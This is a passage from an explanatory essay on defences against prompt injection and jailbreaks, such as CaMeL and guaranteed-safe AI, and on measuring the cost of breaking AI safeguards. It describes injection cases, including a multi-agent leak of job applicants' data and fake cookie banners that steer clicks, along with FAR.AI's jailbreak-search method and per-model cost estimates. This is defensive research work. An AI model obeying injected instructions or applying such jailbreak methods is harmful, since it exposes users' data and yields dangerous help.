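An assistant that has to plan before it sees any data will fail at some jobs. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 multi-step professional tasks, in which a coordinating agent hands work to four specialists. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these losses come from separating the plan from the data.

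Policies can reduce task completion much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. It completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other when policies were off, but 37.5% with both when they were on. Garby and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and with so few tasks the margin of error is about 27 points either way. But they also cite another team's test on workplace messaging tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21.

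Better engineering won't recover all of that loss, because some tasks require what a sensible policy forbids. For example, an assistant told to pay the bill in a file has to take the payment details from the file, so a policy that bars untrusted payment details has to block the payment.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have a harder time still, because they normally look again after every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every step in advance, including what to do if a cookie banner appeared or a click failed. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL's plans on a standard text-based test, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally.

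A simpler design removes a dangerous ability. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, cites a rule from a paper on design patterns that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Data theft by prompt injection requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, so removing any one prevents it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules, but a malicious web page can still mislead the model into giving a wrong answer. OpenAI's security chief said the mode is for people at elevated risk and acknowledged that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

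Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune, since red teams that adapted their attacks to the target beat every frontier model in a large trial. A benchmark like this cannot distinguish a guarantee from a well-trained model, so the case for CaMeL has to rest on the reasoning about its interpreter, which also covers attacks missing from the benchmark.

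### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

That reasoning covers only what the designers specified, and CaMeL's designers specified a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The first two treated a malicious database entry as data, but the third received it as part of its instructions. That agent then emailed job applicants' details to an outsider, even though no agent had violated its own guarantee.

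Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, if agents pass each other ordinary text and any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. Their fix gives the agents a separate channel for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. With the fix, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any model. It lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models.

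An attacker who cannot add a step to an agent's plan may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their tests, a fake cookie banner could lead the agent to a malicious site, because the plan already included steps for dealing with cookie banners. Policies are little help here, since a click at a given point on the screen can't be judged without knowing what is displayed there. They conclude that any defence against branch steering will be probabilistic, so even supporters of guarantees have to ask how hard the remaining attacks on these agents are.

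The interpreter can have flaws of its own. Garby and colleagues found ways for secret values to escape CaMeL's tracking, including a leak through the part that retries failed plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the use of Python as a problem because some of its features make a program hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information goes.

Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small language and proving a theorem about every program written in it. The theorem concerns *noninterference*, which in its simplest form means that changing the untrusted input makes no difference to the trusted output. Because language models respond at random, the condition is about probabilities. For a trusted input *t*, any two untrusted inputs *u* and *u*′, and every possible trusted output *o*,

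Pr(*o* | *t*, *u*) = Pr(*o* | *t*, *u*′)

The proof covers a slightly weaker version of the guarantee, which allows information to leak through whether a program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which applies to the same software that calls the model.

A program in this language can also *endorse* an untrusted value, explicitly allowing a sensitive tool to use it. The agent needs this for tasks such as paying a bill from a file. On one model, it completed 75% of the banking runs with endorsement and 62.5% without it. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked. To refuse, it would have had to recognize the contents as suspicious, which no system that only tracks where data came from can do. CaMeL had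 failed on the same kind of payment in its own evaluation.

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, but some requirements concern the whole plan. For example, a security team might require an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to extend guarantees to such requirements with CaMeLoT, which turns the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a requirement, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planner, which tries to fix the plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It can also use a language model to derive requirements from the user's request, but if that model misreads the request, CaMeLoT may prove that the plan meets the wrong requirements.

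### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for AI systems in general, not only for the data that flows through an agent. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they argue that AI systems at least as safety-critical as critical infrastructure should meet safety standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. A report that a red team spent 100 hours without finding a jailbreak would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

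The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the tools this would need. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's current plan by Nora Ammann, sets out what a proof requires. Engineers first need a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. They then write a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Finally, they need a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the system meets the specification. Finding a certificate for a neural network that controls a power grid may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the certificate, as long as people trust the small program that checks it.

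ARIA originally hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety in this way. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon by default. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight projects, worth £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

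These projects may strengthen many of the controls around a model, but they are a long way from proving that the model itself is safe to release. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, which people will still have to check carefully.

### Which parts of an AI system can have guarantees

A checker can test a rule such as "send documents only to addresses on this list". Nobody has yet written a comparable rule for "never give harmful help". The same explanation of how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and whether it does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. A developer could ban every answer that contains certain words and prove that the software enforces the ban. But that proof would not cover the same information in other words,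 and the ban would also block answers useful to the vaccine researcher. Under Redwood's proposal for a separate biology model, the developer could likewise guarantee that only verified users reach the model, but not that all of them have good intentions.

Supporters of the cost-and-time view can also argue that a guarantee is a very high attack cost with a good argument behind it, since cryptographers describe the strength of encryption as an amount of work. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tests a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. This attack cost comes from counting guesses, as Saltzer and Schroeder did for four-letter passwords. It assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying keys, and it doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key.

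A long key and a good filter still differ greatly in practice. Adding ten bits to a key multiplies the attacker's work by 1,024 and adds almost nothing to the defender's. Raising a filter's block rate from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the expected number of attempts needed to get through by ten, and may mean refusing many more legitimate requests. Cryptographers can also state the assumption their figure depends on, so everyone knows what kind of discovery would overturn it, but nobody can do this for a model's refusal training.

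Both camps would encrypt a model's weights and put fixed limits on an agent's tools. They disagree about what to do with the parts of a system that nobody knows how to guarantee. In the earlier example of the water utility, a developer can guarantee that the agent has no network route to the utility's machines, provided the network software works as specified, but not that the model will refuse to write the attack code however the user phrases the request. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, and a strict supporter of guarantees would keep a sufficiently dangerous model off the market for that reason. On the cost-and-time view, the developer can release the model if breaking its refusals takes long enough for someone to notice, so somebody has to measure how long it takes.

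## The case that attack cost cannot be measured well enough to rely on

Researchers have tried since the early 1990s to predict how long a computer system will hold out against attack. They took their methods from reliability engineering, where engineers can predict roughly how long a pump will last after running a thousand others until they fail. Sceptics doubt that these methods carry over to security, because an attacker deliberately looks for a system's weakest part, whereas a pump fails through ordinary wear.

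### Mean effort to breach

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) starts from a criticism of the US Department of Defense's grades for computer systems. The department graded systems under criteria known as the Orange Book, which covered a system's design and how its makers had developed it. A buyer could not tell from the grade how often attackers would get in, or even whether a system with a higher grade was more secure in use.

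Reliability engineers measure failures over time, but even an insecure system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with *effort*, a single quantity that combines the attacker's money, hours, skill and experience. Effort includes hours spent practising on a different machine. It also includes bribes, which take no time but are more likely to work the larger they are.

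If *E* is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the system's security is the probability that it survives an attack of a given size *e*:

R(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

In the simplest case, each hour of effort has the same chance of success, however many hours have already failed. The probability that the system survives effort *e* is then R(*e*) = exp(−*e*/μ), where μ is the mean effort to breach it. If μ is 100 hours of skilled work, the system has a 90% chance of surviving a ten-hour attack, 61% for fifty hours and 37% for a hundred.

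Littlewood and colleagues were not sure that real attacks follow this pattern. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall over time. They also learn from failure, which should raise it. These effects might cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do. Some attacks may also never succeed, however much effort the attacker puts in. The mean effort would then be infinite, and useless to the owner, even if most attackers got in within a day.

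The simple formula also treats a thousand people who spend an hour each as equivalent to one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether that was reasonable. For a chatbot it probably isn't, because a thousand beginners may all paste in the same trick from a forum, while a specialist with a thousand hours may find something new.

They advised researchers to begin with systems that need only modest security, because fitting such a model takes many breaches. Reliability engineers had already struggled to show that software would almost never fail. The need for many breaches is a problem for AI developers, who most want to measure their protection against attacks they hope never to see.

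### Students as attackers

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University of Technology collected data by inviting students to break into the university's computers. The researchers believed it was the first experiment of its kind. The target was a network of 22 workstations and a shared file server that other people were using for normal work. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year master's students who worked with computers in their spare time. Each had an ordinary user account and could touch the workstations but not the server. Nobody planted any weaknesses, and the usual administrator stayed in charge. An experimenter monitored the attacks and enforced the rules, while the students reported what they had done and why.

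Olovsson and colleagues saw no easy way to quantify expertise, the hardest part of effort to measure, so for their pilot they chose attackers with similar expertise. They could then use hours to measure effort, but only for attackers much like the students in the pilot.

In a later experiment, described in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), Jonsson and Olovsson had undergraduates attack a distributed system and recorded their activity continuously. They proposed that an attack has three phases. In the *learning phase*, the attackers know little about the system, and any breach is mostly luck. In the *standard attack phase*, their chance of success is much higher. It falls in the *innovative attack phase*, when they have to come up with something new.

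*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reported that the times between breaches in the standard attack phase fitted an exponential distribution. A constant chance of success produces this pattern, so the methods used to predict pump failures might also work for break-ins.

This is the best evidence that attack effort can behave predictably, but it is narrower than it looks. The attackers were students, and the regularity appeared in the phase when breaches came most easily. Standard attacks no longer work on a well-defended system, so how long it can hold out depends on the innovative phase, where breaches are rare and the data are thinnest.

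### Time to compromise

Few operators can invite students to attack a power station, so *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) proposes a figure they can calculate instead. The model estimates how many days an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one component of a system. The user supplies the number of known flaws on the component and the attacker's skill level (novice, beginner, intermediate or expert).

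In the model, an attack takes one day if the attacker already has a working *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker without one picks a known flaw and tries to find or write an exploit for it, which takes 5.8 days per try on average. If no known flaw is usable, the attacker waits for a new one, which appears about once every 30 days.

The arithmetic is simplest for an expert, who in this model can exploit any known flaw at the first try. For a component with *v* known flaws, where *v* is at least 1, the expected time in days is

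T = P + 5.8(1 − P), where P = 1 − exp(−450*v*/9447)

P is the chance that the expert has a suitable exploit ready. The model assumes that an expert has 450 exploits available, and a public database listed 9,447 known flaws. Reducing the number of flaws from 19 to 11 lowers P from about 60% to about 41% and raises T from 2.9 to 3.8 days.

Those were the figures for the weakest component of a small industrial control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86% of the flaws that a scanner found across the whole system, but it added less than a day to the estimated time an expert would need to compromise that component. For a novice, the estimate rose from 55.5 days to 79.1. An operator who only counted closed flaws would have greatly overestimated the benefit, so the model is useful even if its numbers are rough. In the same model, an expert's expected time to compromise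 a component with no known flaws is 21 days, because new flaws keep turning up.

McQueen and colleagues' numbers are very rough. They assumed that a novice has 50 exploits, because a website offered 50 that were trivial to use, and that the supply grows exponentially with skill. One expert on the team assessed a sample of 20 flaws to decide how many each kind of attacker could use. They chose one day "somewhat arbitrarily" as the time for an attack with a ready exploit, after comparing the Chalmers work, which suggested about four hours for a pair of attackers, with a security writer's remark that preparing a serious attack takes a few days. They acknowledged that they had not validated the estimates and that they were wrong to assume exploits are spread evenly across flaws.

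Others have since refined the method. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) identified mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original, replaced its four skill levels with a continuous scale, and added the characteristics of each vulnerability. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023), in *Estimating Time-To-Compromise for Industrial Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data*, produced estimates for particular attack techniques. Both used vulnerability data, which is far easier to collect than the timings of real intrusions needed to check the estimates.

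### Scoring an attack by points

Governments and companies use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to certify products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluators score each attack they identify for *attack potential* rather than expressing attack cost in dollars or days. The score adds up points for the time the attack takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. The 2017 edition of the standard's evaluation manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, sets out the points.

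Suppose an expert spends a month extracting a secret key from a payment terminal, using specialised equipment and a design document that the maker shares only with partners. The expert then publishes a full explanation and a program that does the work on an ordinary laptop.

| Factor | Original attack | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month | 4 | Up to one day | 0 |
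| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | | 4 |

A score of 18 falls in the 14 to 19 band, meaning the attack needs "moderate" potential. A score of 4 falls in the lowest band, "basic", and a terminal open to such an attack earns no resistance rating. The terminal has not changed, so a certificate based on the first score would have become misleading on the day of publication.

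The published table, unlike a private judgement, lets two laboratories that disagree about a product compare their entries and see whether they differ over the expertise or the time an attack needs. But adding the points together can give very different attackers the same total. An amateur who works on a product for more than six months, with public information and ordinary tools, scores 19. So does an expert who needs two weeks and the maker's most closely guarded design documents. The maker could guard against the expert by locking up the documents, but that would not stop the amateur.

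### Why a failed attack proves so little

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed much of the research on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008. He found that researchers had seldom tested their methods against data from real systems, and that many had borrowed assumptions from other fields without good evidence that they hold for security. He argued that after almost thirty years nobody could tell which methods worked, and that a manager who relied on one was taking a risk of unknown size, though he did not prove that measurement is impossible. McQueen and colleagues' model is a fair example of the problem, because it rests on assumptions that they openly list as unvalidated.

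Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because attackers may not have tried the right thing yet. Herley concluded that an expert who calls a control necessary can never be proved wrong, because if a company goes without it and suffers no breach, the expert can say the company was lucky. New attacks therefore add to the list of necessary controls, and no evidence can remove any. Under the cost-and-time view, a company could instead keep the controls that raise attack cost the most for the money, but only if someone can measure the increase.

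Claims about attack cost are at least open to refutation. If a developer says that breaking a safeguard takes a skilled person 100 hours, one skilled person who does it in ten proves the developer wrong. The trouble is that nobody can prove the developer right, because attack cost is a minimum. An attacker who can choose among methods with costs *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and so on will pay

C = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, …)

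and the list includes methods that nobody has thought of.

If a red team breaks a safeguard for $40,000, the developer knows that the attack cost is at most $40,000 for an attacker with the same abilities. If a second team does it for $300, the upper bound drops to $300. More testing can only lower this bound. If a red team instead spends $10,000 on each of five methods and they all fail, that is evidence that each of those methods costs more than $10,000, at least for that team, but an untried sixth method might cost $5.

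If red teams spend 300 hours on a safeguard without a breach, and every hour has the same chance of success, Littlewood's formula gives 95% confidence that the mean effort to breach is at least 100 hours. This bound applies to future attackers only if they choose their methods much as the red teams did. Littlewood and colleagues noted that attackers sometimes have to invent what nobody has thought of, so attacks that were once unimaginable become more likely as the work goes on.

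A defender of attack cost as a measure could answer that every science relies on generalisations that it can only fail to refute, and that engineers trust a bridge without testing every possible load. Littlewood and colleagues were themselves unsure whether people or nature would produce the worse surprises. But a bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years has borne most of the loads it is likely to bear, whereas a safeguard that has stood for a year may have been tested only by attackers using last year's methods. The next attacker can read about all of their failures before starting.

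### Defences that passed their own tests

Research on language models has shown how misleading a good test result can be. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study also included an online contest with more than 500 participants, and these human attackers did better still.

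Testing against a fixed set of known attacks measures only what Jonsson and Olovsson call the standard attack phase. The Chalmers students rarely succeeded once they had to invent new attacks, but the researchers who broke these defences were among the most experienced in the field, and their new attacks worked very well. An estimate of the defences' attack cost based on the original tests would have been badly wrong.

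The result is weaker evidence against measurement in general. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences one at a time and faced no account bans, so their success rates do not carry over directly to a commercial service with several layers. They also showed a better way to test. A developer who hires people to adapt their attacks to the defences, and records what they spend, will get a much more realistic upper bound on attack cost than a fixed list of attacks would.

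Fixed tests are easy to repeat and treat every model alike, but their results can be hard to interpret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. Three of the five larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues warn that this may not be real robustness. A model may have failed to understand the disguised request, or refused it because it looked like a jailbreak, and an attacker with a new disguise might do much better. The automatic graders may also have been wrong, since they tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and testers can't estimate the cost of a successful attack until they agree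 on which attacks succeeded.

### Rankings and bounties

One reply to the sceptics is that a developer often needs only a ranking, which can be right even when the inputs are wrong. In McQueen and colleagues' model, if experts have 900 exploits ready instead of 450, the expected time to compromise falls from 3.8 days to 2.7 for the upgraded component and from 2.9 days to 1.8 for the old one. Each estimate falls by more than the original gap between the components, but the upgraded one still takes longer to compromise. An operator can therefore be much more confident that the upgrade helped than that it will hold for any particular number of days.

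The same reasoning supports comparing AI models by giving the same testers the same budget, as Timm and colleagues did when they priced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors that affect both models equally will largely cancel out, but a new attack often changes the estimate for only one. A $5 trick that works only on the first-place model would reverse the order. Such a test ranks models by the cheapest attacks found so far, and the result may depend more on which model the testers understood better than on which is harder to attack.

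A ranking also cannot show that the better model is good enough, because Schwartau's rule requires a protection time in hours. If one model's safeguard holds twice as long as another's but the response takes a week, both safeguards may be useless.

Another reply is to let a market set the price. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed that a software maker offer a public reward for the first report of a new flaw and keep raising it until somebody claims it. While the reward goes unclaimed, its size is some evidence of what a new flaw costs to find. Once somebody claims it, the maker has an upper bound on the price. A bounty also partly answers the objection that a red team tests only the methods it knows, because anyone can try for the money, including people who use methods unknown to the maker.

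An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of a high attack cost than its size suggests. A hunter who sees a one-in-five chance of being first to claim a $50,000 reward has reason to spend at most $10,000 on the search. If nobody claims it, the maker has learned that hunters did not expect to find a flaw for about $10,000, not that an attack would cost at least $50,000. Some hunters work for reputation or fun and will spend more than the reward justifies, which can make an unclaimed bounty stronger evidence than this calculation suggests.

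The bounty market also leaves out some people who matter. A criminal who can earn more by using a flaw than by reporting it will keep quiet, and so will someone who wants a model's help with a weapon and has no interest in the reward. The maker therefore can't tell from an unclaimed bounty whether nobody has found a way in or somebody is already using one. Offering more than the crime is worth can give the criminal a reason to report the flaw, but it doesn't help with the person who wants the weapon.

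The sceptics' objections therefore matter more for some decisions than for others. A developer whose red team breaks a safeguard in an afternoon knows that it is too weak against anyone equally able, without knowing the minimum attack cost. A developer choosing between two filters only needs to rank them, and a fair test or a bounty can do that tolerably well. But a developer who justifies releasing a dangerous model by saying its safeguards are hard to break needs a lower bound on the attack cost, and testing cannot establish one that covers methods nobody has tried.

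## Can the cost of breaking an AI safeguard be measured?

Testers of AI models now publish rankings and upper bounds on attack cost, even without a lower bound that covers untried methods. Some report the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard, and others report the dollars an attacker would spend.

Both groups look mainly for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models explains that this is because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every exchange, and had a 90% chance of finding each one, would get through 50 exchanges only about once in 200 tries.

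### Hours of expert work

Davies's red team at the UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In the best-known comparison, the institute tested two models released six months apart on biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

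The expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public to break the first model, while the team had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Jonsson and Olovsson would have called the first a standard attack and the second an innovative one. The factor of 40 therefore depends partly on what other people had published. Without the public attack, the first model might have taken hours to break too.

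Davies has also compared different kinds of request and different developers.

| Comparison | Quickest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

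Reporting a single time to break a whole model can therefore mislead. A developer could truthfully advertise that one kind of harmful request took five hours to get through, even if the model gives other kinds of harmful help after ten minutes. Davies thinks this is why a model can look robust in its developer's documents while people on social media break it within days.

The differences come mostly from how much work developers put into their safeguards. The Institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to jailbreak.

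For cyberattacks, the clearest figure comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. The Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. The Institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because OpenAI had made a configuration error in the version it provided.

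The Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes after each one. The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar attacks. The time needed to find each new jailbreak is a better measure of attack cost than the number already fixed. If the tenth takes as long to find as the first, the fixes have blocked particular jailbreaks without raising the attack cost.

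### Whose hours, and with what access

The Institute's experts get information and access that a criminal doesn't have. When testing GPT-5.6, they read the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the program that checks answers, and they learned at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In an earlier collaboration on biology, OpenAI also gave the Institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. During testing, OpenAI switched off selected protections and account enforcement so that the team could examine parts of the safeguards separately.

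This access makes an attack quicker. An outsider would have to work out from refusals what the Institute could read directly, and would lose accounts along the way. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, much of the difficulty of attacking Birch came from repeated bans, which a tester with enforcement switched off doesn't face. The Institute's times therefore probably underestimate how long an equally skilled outsider would need.

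The attacker's skill matters even more, as the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Its team had spent two years building tools and collecting methods by the time Davies gave his figures, which don't include that work. An hour of an expert's time can also include a great many attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which the team sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot before it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

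The team also keeps improving, which makes times from different years hard to compare. If its experts become twice as fast between two tests, a safeguard that has become twice as strong will take as long to break as before. Davies reports that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours may therefore understate how much the best safeguards improved, at least against the older attacks.

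Anthropic's tests of its classifiers show that the effort needed to break a safeguard depends heavily on who attacks it. In its first bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. If every hour had the same chance of success, Littlewood's formula would give 95% confidence that the mean effort to break the safeguard was at least 1,000 hours. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week, and one participant got through all eight questions with a universal jailbreak. The red team that Cunningham and colleagues later used found jailbreaks against Anthropic's older classifiers after an average of 27 hours each.

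The three tests used different versions and rules, so they don't show that the classifiers became weaker. But 1,000 hours and 27 hours are too far apart to treat an hour as a fixed unit. Most hours in a public contest come from people who will never succeed, while members of a professional team have broken safeguards before. A developer who reports only total hours can make a safeguard look stronger by recruiting more beginners.

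### How FAR.AI put a price on a jailbreak

A program can run the same attacks on every model, without the fatigue or learning that can affect a human tester's results. Timm and colleagues used this approach for FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These combine in more than 100 million valid ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They called each combination a candidate.

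They tested the candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that stated no purpose but asked for information that was dangerous in itself. In the other half, the harmful aim was plain. Using both kinds makes it harder for a candidate to pass by exploiting one way of asking.

Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages, with a separate result for each model and domain:

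1. Each candidate faced eight requests in the domain and went forward if it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to work on at least half.
3. Those still in the test faced all 72 requests. A candidate that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The opening stage alone took 240,000 prompts across the four main models. A candidate whose true success rate is 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing, so this stage should reject few good candidates if the grading is accurate.

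Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average of $278. Each average is the money spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies total spending of roughly $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These totals are fairly close, so Gemini looks almost five times as expensive to break mainly because the search found far fewer jailbreaks for it.

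FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower average of $24 for Grok's cyber domain. A domain's figure can be lower than the model's overall figure because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts in each domain's average but only once in the overall figure.

### The cost of finding the first one

An attacker doesn't need 63 universal jailbreaks, and the average says little about what it costs to find one. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second figure, the expected cost to an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first success:

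expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

Take an invented model on which each attempt costs $0.05. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. A candidate that passes has to be tested on 103 requests in all, because a test of that size can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75%. If a tenth of candidates pass the screen, the average number of attempts per candidate is

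8 + 0.1 × (103 − 8) = 17.5

Suppose that the pool holds 1,000 candidates, and that about 20 of them would pass both tests. The attacker expects to go through about 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 candidates. Suppose also that many of the 20 are variations on the same trick, so the correction doubles the cost. The expected cost is

$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50

The screen saves the attacker a lot of money. Without it, running all 103 attempts on every candidate would cost about $515 in the same case. For chemical weapons requests, Timm and colleagues estimated that skipping the screen would raise the cost from $102 to $719 on Grok and from $307 to about $3,300 on Gemini.

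The correction for near-duplicates is harder to justify. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. But an attacker who draws at random from this pool will find a working candidate just as quickly whether or not the 20 are alike. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of tricks, which might not include the one that works.

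The estimates for the four models were as follows.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Biological | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |

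Breaking Grok's safeguards in the cyber domain has an expected cost of $206 but an average cost of $24. The expected cost discounts near-duplicates, which the average counts as separate finds, and includes the cost to the attacker of a more thorough check. Comparisons between models need to use the same measure, because comparing Grok's expected cost of $206 with Gemini's overall average of $278 would make the two look almost equal.

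### Why twelve cells show the same figure

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, the number of working candidates in the formula is zero and the expected cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues avoid this with a statistical rule called the *rule of three*. If a pool of this size contained three working candidates on average, a test would find none only about 5% of the time, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. A test that finds none therefore gives 95% confidence that the average is no more than three. Timm and colleagues use three in the formula instead of zero and report the result as a lower bound on the expected cost.

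The floor of "more than $14.2k" depends on how many candidates they tried and what the attempts cost, so it doesn't measure any one model's strength. If they had tried ten times as many random candidates and all had failed, the floor would have been about ten times higher with no change to the model. The table also gives the same floor for all four models, although their developers charge different prices for queries.

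FAR.AI classes anything above $5,000 as strong, so Grok 4.5 gets the same biology rating as Claude Fable 5, even though the table puts Grok's other domains at $102 to $206. Grok's biology safeguards may be stronger than its others, since the developers the Institute tested often protected biology most heavily. But the two models' identical figures don't show that their biology safeguards are equally strong. FAR.AI also wrongly announced that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from either the random or the expert search.

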